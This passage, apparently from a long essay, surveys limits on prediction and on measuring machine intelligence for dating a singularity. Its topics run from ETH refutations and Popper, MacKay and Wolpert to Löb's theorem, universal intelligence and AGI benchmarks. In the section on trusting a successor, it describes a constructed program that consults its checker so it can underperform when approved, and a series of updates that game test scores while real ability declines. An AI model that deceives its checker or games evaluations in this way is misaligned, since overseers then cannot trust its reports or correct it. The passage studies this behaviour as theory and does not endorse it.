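People also rely on limits that nobody has proved. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can meet every condition in a list, where each condition has a form such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*: for some fixed number *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The hypothesis is defined without reference to an observer, so if it is true, it applies to a superintelligence as much as to a student.

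On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it is false. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, explain that OpenAI's algorithm replaces *cn* in the exponent with a multiple of

n × (log log n) / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so for any *c* > 0 the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation. An internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

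About two years earlier, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch had written down his reasons for believing the hypothesis. He published them unchanged on November 1 in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). Many people had tried to find a faster algorithm and failed, he wrote, and in his opinion none existed. He had given similar reasons for the two assumptions about basic problems that an Anthropic model refuted the same month. These reasons were evidence only about what human researchers had found.

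The practical limit has hardly moved. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a problem. The formula also shows how slowly the improvement arrives. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction that multiplies *n* is 0.75 for 2⁶⁴ variables and still 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶. Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs engineers already use for such problems.

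Researchers had also used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard. Those arguments no longer work, though their conclusions may still be true. For example, the new algorithm doesn't help with the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Finzi and colleagues' results on pseudorandom generators also depend on an unproved assumption, which is that some calculations are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse.

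A proved limit is more secure, but applies only to the methods that the proof covers. In October, OpenAI showed that a computer can multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers in roughly n^2.25 steps. Gasarch expected that either somebody would soon improve on this or people would gradually suspect that it was the best possible. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), he admits that it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. OpenAI did so in November, for every method built from additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. The proof shows that at least n^2.25/2 of the operations must be multiplications or divisions, so even a superintelligence will never find a method of that kind that needs fewer. The proof doesn't cover methods that work directly on the individual bits of the numbers, so a faster one of those may still exist.

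## What a mind can know of its own limits

If each observer has its own prediction horizon, an observer that wants to date the singularity has to locate its own horizon by predicting its future performance. This raises problems that predicting the weather does not. Most of them arise because the observer is predicting itself, so a more intelligent observer would face them too.

### Popper on future knowledge

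The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a society can't predict its own future knowledge. His target was historicism, the view that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to foretell what comes next. As naimisha_forest recounts in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper had worked out the main arguments of *The Poverty of Historicism* by 1935, but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In his 1957 preface he announced that he had now refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The core of the argument is:

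1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. People can't predict, by rational or scientific methods, how their own scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore people can't predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Popper argued that anyone who could say today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with a Stone Age man who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so invents it himself.

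People can predict that they will learn something without predicting what it is. A doctor whose drug trial reports tomorrow can be sure that she will soon know whether the drug works. But she can't know today that she will learn that it works, because then she could already conclude that it does. The same holds for degrees of belief. Suppose she thinks the drug has a 60 percent chance of working, and expects the report to move her estimate to either 90 percent or 10 percent. To be consistent, she must give the good report a 62.5 percent chance, so that her possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 60 percent. She can therefore predict how much she will learn without expecting her estimate to rise or fall on average.

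People can also predict the effects of a discovery without knowing its content. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20 percent with each doubling of total production since the 1970s, and an analyst can extend that trend without knowing how engineers will achieve the next reduction. The newsletter readers who forecast AI's FrontierMath score for 2025 almost exactly didn't need to solve any of the problems. Popper accepted that some social predictions were possible, and said his argument ruled out only those that the growth of knowledge might upset. Much of history is therefore still open to prediction, because many outcomes depend far more on how fast knowledge grows than on what it consists of.

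The argument is also limited to a society's predictions about itself. A teacher can say in September what her students will know about fractions by June, although the students can't. A superhuman AI might predict the next decade of human mathematics in the same way, but it would be no better able than Popper's scientists to predict its own discoveries.

### MacKay's forecast that its subject need not accept

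Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, found a similar limit in individual choices. In *Man as a Mechanism*, a talk from the same period, MacKay (1960) discussed studying the brain the way physiologists study the heart or kidneys. In *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, his 1960 article in *Mind*, he assumed for the sake of argument that the brain works like clockwork, so an onlooker with enough data could predict any decision.

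Suppose such an onlooker writes down that a diner will order tea, seals the note, and turns out to be right. MacKay argued that the diner would not have been wrong to reject the forecast beforehand. Her beliefs are part of the state of her brain, and the onlooker had calculated from a brain state that didn't include the belief "I am going to order tea". If she had read the note, the calculation would no longer have described her brain.

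The onlooker could try to allow for this by calculating what she would order after reading each possible note, and the result depends on her character.

| Note she reads | A contrary diner orders | An obliging diner orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tea | Tea |
| "You will order tea" | Coffee | Tea |
| "You will order coffee" | Tea | Coffee |

No note can come true if the contrary diner reads it. The coffee note comes true for the obliging diner only because she accepts it, so she would make no mistake by rejecting it. Neither diner has a forecast that she must accept regardless of what she decides.

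The onlooker's sealed note would be correct even if the diner had the same data and was equally intelligent, or much more so. In *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, Fink asks whether this kind of indeterminacy lies in the world, in what people know, or in logic. MacKay placed it in logic, because he had assumed that physics fully determined the diner's order.

In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, the mathematician David Wolpert (2017) objects to MacKay's argument. He argues that a forecast can take account of its subject learning it, as engineers' methods for controlling machines routinely do. He is right, and the obliging diner is an example. But MacKay needs only the weaker claim that such a forecast depends on the subject accepting it.

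Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an election forecast can come true even though everyone reads it and reacts, if the result changes smoothly with the forecast. Suppose that when a pollster publishes a forecast of *f* percent for a candidate, the candidate gets 40 + 0.2*f* percent. A forecast of 45 produces a result of 49 and is wrong, but a forecast of 50 produces a result of 50. This reasoning doesn't extend to a choice between tea and coffee, because there is no option between the two.

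A public forecast of a singularity could be self-defeating, like the contrary diner's note. If a government believed that its experts would lose their foresight in 2035, it might slow AI development or pay for better forecasting.

### Wolpert's inference devices

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) formalizes limits of this sort, starting with the set of all possible histories of the universe. An *inference device* is anything inside the universe that has a setting, such as the question put to it, and gives a yes-or-no answer. It may be a computer, a person, or a scientist reading a thermometer. The device *infers* a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setting guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is this the value?" in every possible history in which the device has that setting.

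Wolpert's smallest example has only three histories. Here the quantity is the state of the sky at noon.

| History | Setting | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | Clear |
| B | 2 | No | Clear |
| C | 1 | No | Cloudy |

With setting 1, the device correctly answers "Is it clear?" in A and C. With setting 2, it correctly answers "Is it cloudy?" in B, the only history with that setting. So the device infers the state of the sky. The definition is weak, because with setting 2 the device would be right even if it answered no by accident.

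The quantity can also be the device's own answer. The device can correctly answer "Is your answer yes?" with either yes or no, but it cannot correctly answer "Is your answer no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer isn't no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because its answer is no. This is true for every setting of the device, so no device can infer everything about itself.

Wolpert also gives the question a physical form. He starts with every state a deterministic universe could be in at 11 a.m. with the device displaying yes, and uses the laws of physics to work out what those states become by noon. He then asks the device whether the universe will be outside that group of states at noon. This question about the universe's future is equivalent to "Is your answer no?" The device will get it wrong even if it has unlimited computing power or is told the correct answer in advance.

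The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature, and to which nothing would be uncertain. Wolpert's result shows that no such intellect could be part of the universe it predicts. Adding more such intellects and a supervisor to choose among them wouldn't avoid the problem, because the whole team would count as one device.

A separate result concerns two devices that Wolpert calls Bob and Alice. Someone asks Bob, "Is Alice's answer yes?" and asks Alice, "Is Bob's answer no?"

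| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Bob |
| Yes | No | Alice |
| No | Yes | Alice |
| No | No | Bob |

Wolpert proves that two inference devices can't each infer the other if they are *distinguishable*, meaning that any setting of one can occur together with any setting of the other. One of them may still infer the other. In any group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest.

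These theorems assume very little about physics and nothing about how clever the devices are, but they do require each device to be inside the universe and its answers to be always right. If the devices only have to be right with high probability, two distinguishable devices can predict each other almost perfectly, provided the troublesome combinations of settings are rare enough. Wolpert recovers a firm limit when each device has two settings that are equally likely and independent of the other device's. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a coin toss, the product of the two accuracies can't exceed ¼. Both devices can reach ½, for instance, if each answers one of its two questions perfectly and guesses the other.

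The limits also don't prevent most ordinary forecasting. Wolpert shows that, for any single quantity, some possible device can infer it. A weather service that can't predict its own answers may still be excellent at predicting rain.

Locating one's horizon means knowing what one doesn't know, and Wolpert's framework is of little help with this. He proves that when a device knows something, in his technical sense, it also knows that it knows it. But he says it isn't clear how to state the corresponding rule for ignorance.

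### Trusting a stronger successor

A machine that designs a better version of itself needs to trust that the successor will use its greater intelligence for the same goals, even though the machine can't predict the successor's actions in detail. Researchers call this problem *Vingean reflection*. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper on it by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who wanted agents to be able to reason reliably about their future versions. The Alignment Forum's *Vingean reflection* gives a rule of thumb that the agent should describe its successor's actions only in general terms. For example, it might try to show that every action the successor takes will be safe, without working out which actions those are.

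In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only when they can prove that an action is safe. They found that a theorem Martin Löb had published in 1955 is an obstacle to this approach. Let S be a consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem as follows: if S proves "if X is provable, then X is true", then S proves X.

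The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose S proves "if X is provable in S, then X is true".
2. Add "X is false" to S as a new axiom. The enlarged system can now prove that X isn't provable in S.
3. If X isn't provable in S, adding "X is false" can't cause a contradiction. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency.
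4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must therefore be inconsistent.
5. If adding "X is false" causes a contradiction, S already proves X.

S can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. If it could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1.

Suppose an agent designs a much faster successor that uses the same axioms and also acts only on proofs of safety. To approve the design, the agent would like to establish that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can establish this only for actions it can already prove safe itself. It would have to do the successor's thinking in advance, which removes the point of building one. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that the agent can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound.

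An agent can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless line of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) says that such results cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome rather than the best one.

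The trouble extends beyond machines that modify themselves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the usual logics of knowledge and belief in economics, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning. It proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

Löb's theorem rules out blanket trust, but an agent can still check changes one at a time. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every change a system makes to itself should come with its own proof. But no automatic check can approve all the good changes and reject all the others. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* with a program much like the contrary diner. The program contains a copy of the checker, which it uses to find out whether it will be accepted. It then works badly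 if accepted and well if rejected. The result still holds if the checker can use randomness and make mistakes up to a third of the time.

A checker can succeed if it only has to judge how programs perform in tests of limited length. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the test score while lowering true performance. For example, if each update fixes one of 1,000 tested tasks and breaks two untested ones, then after 100 updates the program passes 100 more tests but can do 100 fewer tasks overall.

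### What probability recovers

Löb's theorem is about proof, so an agent that reasons with probabilities may escape it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. The paper sketches some conditions under which agents that maximize expected value keep their properties over time. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also abandons exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

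Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which programs trade bets on statements. The algorithm sets prices so that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If such a trader can spot a pattern of errors in the prices, the prices eventually change.

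If no fast program can find a pattern in the distant digits of pi, a logical inductor learns to assign about 10 percent to each possible value of a digit it has had no time to compute. It also learns roughly what its own current probabilities are. Conditional on its later probability for a statement being above 90 percent, it assigns that statement about 90 percent or more now. This is close to the trust in a successor that proof can't supply. But these guarantees hold only in the long run, and nobody knows how long that is for a given question. The algorithm is also far too slow to use.

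Another approach uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes how the oracle handles a program that uses it to check whether the program is more than 50 percent likely to print 1, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Either definite answer would be false, so the oracle answers at random, and the program prints 1 exactly half the time. Simon's pollster similarly found a forecast that stayed correct after it was published. The oracle's answers reflect the program's exact probabilities but can't predict what it will print.

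Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues use such oracles to correct flaws in Hutter's earlier ideal agent, AIXI. AIXI considers every computable world, but no computer can carry out AIXI's own reasoning, so it doesn't consider worlds that contain a second AIXI. It also treats itself as separate from the world. The new agents consider worlds that include themselves, and they predict their own actions as well as everything else. Their predictions converge on the true probabilities even when the agents they are predicting are also predicting them.

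However, no computer can run the agents, and they can predict one another consistently only if they all consult the same oracle. One version of the theory also requires them to share the same initial beliefs and to plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Another version avoids those restrictions but has to assign arbitrary probabilities to programs that never finish.

Even these ideal agents can be permanently wrong about themselves. An agent may believe that departing from its habits would be a sign that it lives in a terrible world. It then never departs from them, so it never finds out that the belief is false. Meulemans and colleagues also leave open how such an agent could safely change its own decision procedure, which a self-improving AI would have to do.

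### Bounding a horizon without locating it

Wolpert's theorem covers superhuman machines, so it proves that even a machine that could see past every human horizon would have questions it couldn't reliably answer. Calling this a singularity for the machine is an interpretation, because the unanswerable questions might all be as contrived as "Is your answer no?" Popper's argument gives the interpretation more support, because a machine that kept making discoveries that shaped events couldn't know beforehand what those discoveries would be. But it might still predict most of what mattered to it from trends or its own plans.

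An observer can often put limits on its horizon without knowing exactly where it is. If Lorenz was right about the atmosphere, a meteorologist can be sure that her horizon for daily weather is less than about three weeks away. Disagreement between forecasters can also reveal a limit. Suppose one gives an event in 2036 a 90 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, will be 0.01 and 0.64 if it happens, and 0.81 and 0.04 if it doesn't. The averages are 0.325 and 0.425, both worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50 percent. If they disagree this much on every question about 2036, at least one of them has no foresight about that year, and they can work this out today. Agreement proves much less, since forecasters can share a mistake.

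Scores alone can locate a horizon only after the results are in, and by then it may have moved. A calibrated forecaster can estimate their score earlier. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. When such a forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, their expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 at 90 percent, 0.21 at 70 percent and 0.25 at 50 percent. If they are about equally confident on all questions and need a score of 0.23, as the invented panels did, they reach their horizon when that confidence falls to about 64 percent.

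A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events will happen. In a city where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes a wet day from a dry one. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who may choose forecasts at random can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the method. A good calibration record therefore makes a forecaster's statements of uncertainty more believable, but it doesn't show that they can see far ahead.

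The shortcut also assumes that forecasters will be as well calibrated on new questions as they were on old ones. No theorem guarantees this, and a singularity might make it false. For instance, the superforecasters had outstanding records on other subjects but forecast AI's result at the Mathematical Olympiad poorly.

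## Whether intelligence can be measured without reference to a judge

If a singularity is defined as the moment when machines surpass human intelligence, dating it doesn't require finding the point beyond which prediction fails. It does require comparing the intelligence of machines and people. If that comparison rests on a judge's verdict, the date of the singularity depends on the judge. If there is a scale that needs no judge, the singularity is as objective an event as the world's population reaching eight billion.

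### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out to build such a scale. They start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. It can be a program or a person pushing buttons.
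- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program can describe.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*.
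- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The result, Υ (upsilon), is a number between 0 and 1. Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it does well in one fairly complex environment, chess, and badly in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter expect even a very basic learning program to score higher.

Legg and Hutter had to decide how much early rewards should count. Suppose one agent immediately finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns the first leads 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads 936 to 900. To avoid choosing a cutoff, they include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards.

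The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. An agent that expects answers like 58 fails in simple environments, which have the most weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The four numbers don't rule out 58, so an agent that prefers 10 is assuming that the world tends to be simple. Scientists have done well with that assumption, but the intelligence measure takes it for granted.

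A case with only two environments shows how the sum works. In Puzzle, an agent earns rewards by alternating between two buttons. In Trap, it earns the full reward if it never presses a button, and nothing if it presses one on its first turn. An agent called Learner presses buttons from the start to find out what they do, and earns 0.8 in Puzzle and 0 in Trap. An agent called Idler never does anything, and earns 0 in Puzzle and 1 in Trap. Suppose the shortest program for Puzzle is 2 bits long and the shortest for Trap is 5 bits. Real programs would be much longer, but the arithmetic is the same.

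| Agent | Puzzle (weight 1/4) | Trap (weight 1/32) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Idler | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |

Learner scores more than six times as high as Idler, which seems right.

### The upper bound

Hutter called the measure "objective" and "non-anthropocentric" in 2012, and the formula has no term for people or judges. He also pointed out that the measure has a maximum, which is the score of AIXI, the ideal agent he had defined earlier. AIXI always picks the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the environments that fit its experience so far, with the same weights as in the formula, so no agent can score higher.

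No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can run AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter don't consider this a flaw in a definition. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind. People can test a sequence only for particular patterns, but if randomness meant passing those tests, somebody could construct a sequence that passed them all and still had a different pattern. On this view, an agent's intelligence is a fact whether or not anyone can work it out, as mind-independence requires.

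A singularity defined by Υ could not involve infinite intelligence, since no score exceeds 1. But other scales for the same agents have no upper limit, as Hutter showed with chess, and he doubts the limit would make much practical difference if a tiny advantage decided which agents survived. How far intelligence can rise above the human level matters more for a singularity, and Hutter doesn't know the answer. He thinks humans are probably far below AIXI but can't rule out that they are already close to it. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score very well compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing sensory input.

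The measure also ignores speed. The agent and the environment take turns, so an agent that thinks for a century before each action scores the same as one that makes the same choices in a second. The minds in the speed-doubling example could run a million times faster without changing their scores.

### Changing the reference machine

K depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Legg and Hutter argued that the choice of machine hardly matters. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a suitable translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K.

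But even a few bits can reverse a ranking. Suppose that on another machine, Trap takes 2 bits to describe and Puzzle takes 5.

| Agent | Puzzle (weight 1/32) | Trap (weight 1/4) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.8 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Idler | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

Idler now scores ten times as high as Learner, although both agents behave as before. Each program's length changed by three bits, which multiplies or divides its weight by eight.

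Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this can happen with the full formula. For any agent that a computer can run, such as one that does nothing, they construct an environment that acts normally as long as the agent in it behaves the same way, and gives no reward after the first deviation. On a machine that makes this environment very simple to describe, doing nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. An AIXI built for that machine would also do nothing, because it would expect any other action to end its rewards, and on an ordinary machine its score could be close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter had called objective three years earlier, is "entirely subjective".

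The choice of machine causes much less trouble in pure prediction. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so it eventually corrects its wrong starting assumptions, and a bad machine adds only a limited number of errors. An agent sees only the results of what it does. If it never presses a button because it expects disaster, it can stay wrong forever, like the ideal agents that never depart from their habits.

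No agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, so this comparison can't replace weights in ranking agents by intelligence. Leike and Hutter show that for any two agents that behave differently, each has an environment that rewards it forever and never rewards the other.

The remaining option is to exclude unnatural machines. The physicist Markus Müller tried to identify natural ones by how easily machines imitate each other, but found that his method gives no answer. Another idea is to require that short programs can translate between the chosen machine and an ordinary one in both directions. Leike and Hutter reply that someone would still have to choose the ordinary one. The bad machines are also fairly close to ordinary ones by this standard. A machine that keeps an agent idle unless the agent expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward needs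 only about 10 bits to imitate an ordinary machine.

In practice, researchers pick a reference machine. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns the formula into a test that runs agents on a random sample of environments, with a very small programming language as the reference machine. Anyone who uses the same language and a large enough sample should get nearly the same scores.

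The reference machine is a convention, like the reference observer in a definition based on failed prediction. Once it is chosen, nobody's opinion or reasoning ability affects the score, so "subjective" is a misleading word for what Leike and Hutter proved. The choice would matter for a singularity if AI outscored people on some reasonable machines but not on others. If the result differed only on machines built to reward idleness, it would be safe to ignore those machines.

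### Bennett's diagnosis

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that the problem with the reference machine comes from a mistaken idea of software. Descartes held that the mind is a separate substance that acts on the body. Bennett argues that AI researchers similarly treat a program as a mind that acts through a computer, which he calls *computational dualism*. A program does nothing until hardware interprets it, so it makes no sense to ask how good a program is without saying what runs it. For example, if you type 1 + 1 × 2 into a cheap calculator, it may add first and show 4, while a scientific calculator multiplies first and shows 3.

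He proposes to describe mind, body and surroundings as one system, and to define tasks only by their inputs and correct outputs. He also replaces simplicity with *weakness*, the number of possible situations that are compatible with a rule. A learner should choose the weakest rule that fits its examples. Suppose every example of good driving that a learner has seen took place on a Tuesday. "The light is red and the car has stopped" and "the light is red, the car has stopped and it is Tuesday" both fit the examples. The learner should choose the first, which is compatible with more situations, and will then stop at red lights on Wednesdays too. Unlike simplicity, weakness does not depend on how someone writes the rule down.

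Bennett proves that if all tasks are equally likely, no way of choosing a rule learns from fewer examples than choosing the weakest correct one. He uses this to define an upper bound on intelligence without a reference machine. For a given task, the most intelligent system combines the weakest correct rule with the *vocabulary*, or set of distinctions the system can make, that allows the weakest rules. The largest possible vocabulary always allows them. Bennett says no real system can reach the bound, because anything people build can make only a finite number of distinctions, and having too many would make its tasks unmanageable.

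Bennett's bound avoids one convention but relies on others, including the choice of vocabulary. If the vocabulary includes the days of the week, the first driving rule is compatible with seven times as many situations as the second. Without those words, a learner can't state the difference between the rules. Treating all tasks as equally likely is also a choice of weights. Bennett defends it by arguing that the environment has no preference among goals, but the number of tasks depends on how finely one divides the possible states of the world. His bound also applies to only one task at a time, so it doesn't rank a machine that is better at chemistry against a person who is better at raising children.

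Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed. An upper limit on intelligence doesn't support that by itself, because he doesn't show how far below the limit people are. A machine could be much more limited than AIXI and still be far more capable than any human.

### Intelligence in the eye of the beholder

Alan Turing doubted that intelligence was a property of the machine alone. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent is determined "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. People who can explain and predict a machine's behavior have little temptation to call it intelligent. So one person may find a machine intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does not.

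Turing wrote out instructions for playing chess that a person could follow on paper without understanding them. He reported that a weak player might find it quite hard to tell whether they were playing another weak player or someone following the instructions. Anyone who had read the instructions would have been less impressed by the play.

Turing's remark connects the two main ways of defining a singularity, by superhuman intelligence and by the failure of prediction. If people call a machine intelligent only when they can't predict it, each observer will see both at the same time. A superintelligence that could predict people in detail might not consider them intelligent. But Turing was describing when people call something intelligent. A spectator who learns how a chess program works may stop calling it intelligent and still lose to it. A singularity defined by what machines can do therefore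 doesn't depend on whether observers consider them intelligent.

In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer has no intelligence apart from its users. He distinguished features of the world that exist regardless of what anyone thinks, such as mountains and molecules, from those that exist only because people treat things in a certain way, such as money. He put human intelligence in the first group and computer intelligence in the second. In his view, a computer only switches electrical states, and people interpret those states as numbers, words or chess moves. Searle concluded that people needn't fear that computers will decide to destroy humanity, because computers have no beliefs or desires to act on. He accepted that somebody could program robots to kill people.

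Even if Searle is right about this, it makes little difference to most definitions of the singularity. Voltages may count as chess moves only because people interpret them that way, but a drug can cure patients and a factory can build more factories whether or not anyone interprets what they do. If a machine with no intelligence in Searle's sense designed a better machine, and that one designed a better one still, the growth would be as real as if the machines had minds. His argument matters only if the singularity is defined as the arrival of genuine minds superior to human ones. By that definition, if Searle is right, ordinary computers could never bring it about, however much they changed the world.

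The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a middle way between these positions in his 1991 article *Real Patterns*. People often predict a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, which he called taking the *intentional stance*. Someone playing against a chess computer, for example, expects it to protect its queen and doesn't try to calculate its voltages. Dennett argued that if this works better than chance, the predictor has found a real pattern. His test, borrowed from the mathematics of complexity, was that data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list of the data. The pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it, but only someone who takes the intentional stance can see it.

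In an earlier essay, Dennett imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything people do from physics alone, without needing to think of people as having beliefs. Suppose a stockbroker decides to buy 500 shares in General Motors. A Martian could predict the exact motions of the broker's fingers on the telephone or the vibrations of his voice. Dennett argued that the Martian would still miss something real about the stock market unless it also saw that countless other motions would have placed the same order.

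Dennett's Martians are a useful test of whether intelligence depends on the observer's reasoning capacity. They reason far better than people, so they don't need the shortcut of predicting behavior from beliefs and desires, but it would still work if they tried it. Observers differ in whether they need the pattern and whether they notice it. Dennett allowed that two observers might describe the same behavior with different patterns, each with its own errors, and that no further fact would make one of them right. So the question of whether a machine is intelligent may sometimes have no single answer. Many cases are still clear, since no useful pattern makes a thermostat a better planner than a person.

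### The well-educated adult

Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) use a human standard. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided this into ten abilities, such as reasoning, vision and long-term memory, and made each worth 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent.

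This definition uses human ability as a benchmark, just as ultrasound is defined by the upper limit of human hearing, so an alien could apply it and get the same result. But like Υ, it depends on the choice of weights. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories. If that ability counted for half of the total and the other nine shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to about 32 percent.

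Critics object to using humans as the yardstick. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, argues that human intelligence is highly specialized and seems general to people only because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to solve. A machine might change the world without matching an adult at some of the ten abilities, and the definition would not count it. François Chollet, who designs tests for AI, defends a human frame of reference. He argues that no system can be good at all possible problems, so every measure of intelligence has to be limited to a range of tasks, and the human range is the one people know and care about. He seems right that someone has to choose the tasks, but that doesn't require using human performance as the unit.

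Human performance is a particularly poor unit for measuring machines that surpass it. One common measure of AI progress is how long a human professional would take to do the tasks that a system completes half the time. A task that no professional could ever finish has no length on this scale, so the scale cannot measure a superhuman machine's ability to do such tasks.

Ordinary tests reach their limit sooner. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020. Guessing would score 25 percent. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 percent by 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent in 2025. Companies then mostly stopped reporting the results. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a system that answers everything correctly should score only about 93 percent. To score much higher, it would have to reproduce the errors in the answer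 key. The test would then measure agreement with the people who wrote it, making them unintentional judges.

AI companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the models' abilities stay below some dangerous level, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out. A test that every new model passes can't show this. The post suggests unsolved problems as a possible replacement. These have no answer key, and the people who set them don't have to be able to solve them.

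Unsolved problems in mathematics can test intelligence with hardly any need for a judge. The programs that checked Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have accepted the same proof from a student. Chess is similar, since the rules determine who has won. But many abilities that matter to a singularity, such as judging which research is worth doing or persuading a government, have no such checker. Unsolved problems also produce only a list of achievements, and someone must decide what each achievement is worth before the list can show how far apart two systems are.

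### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

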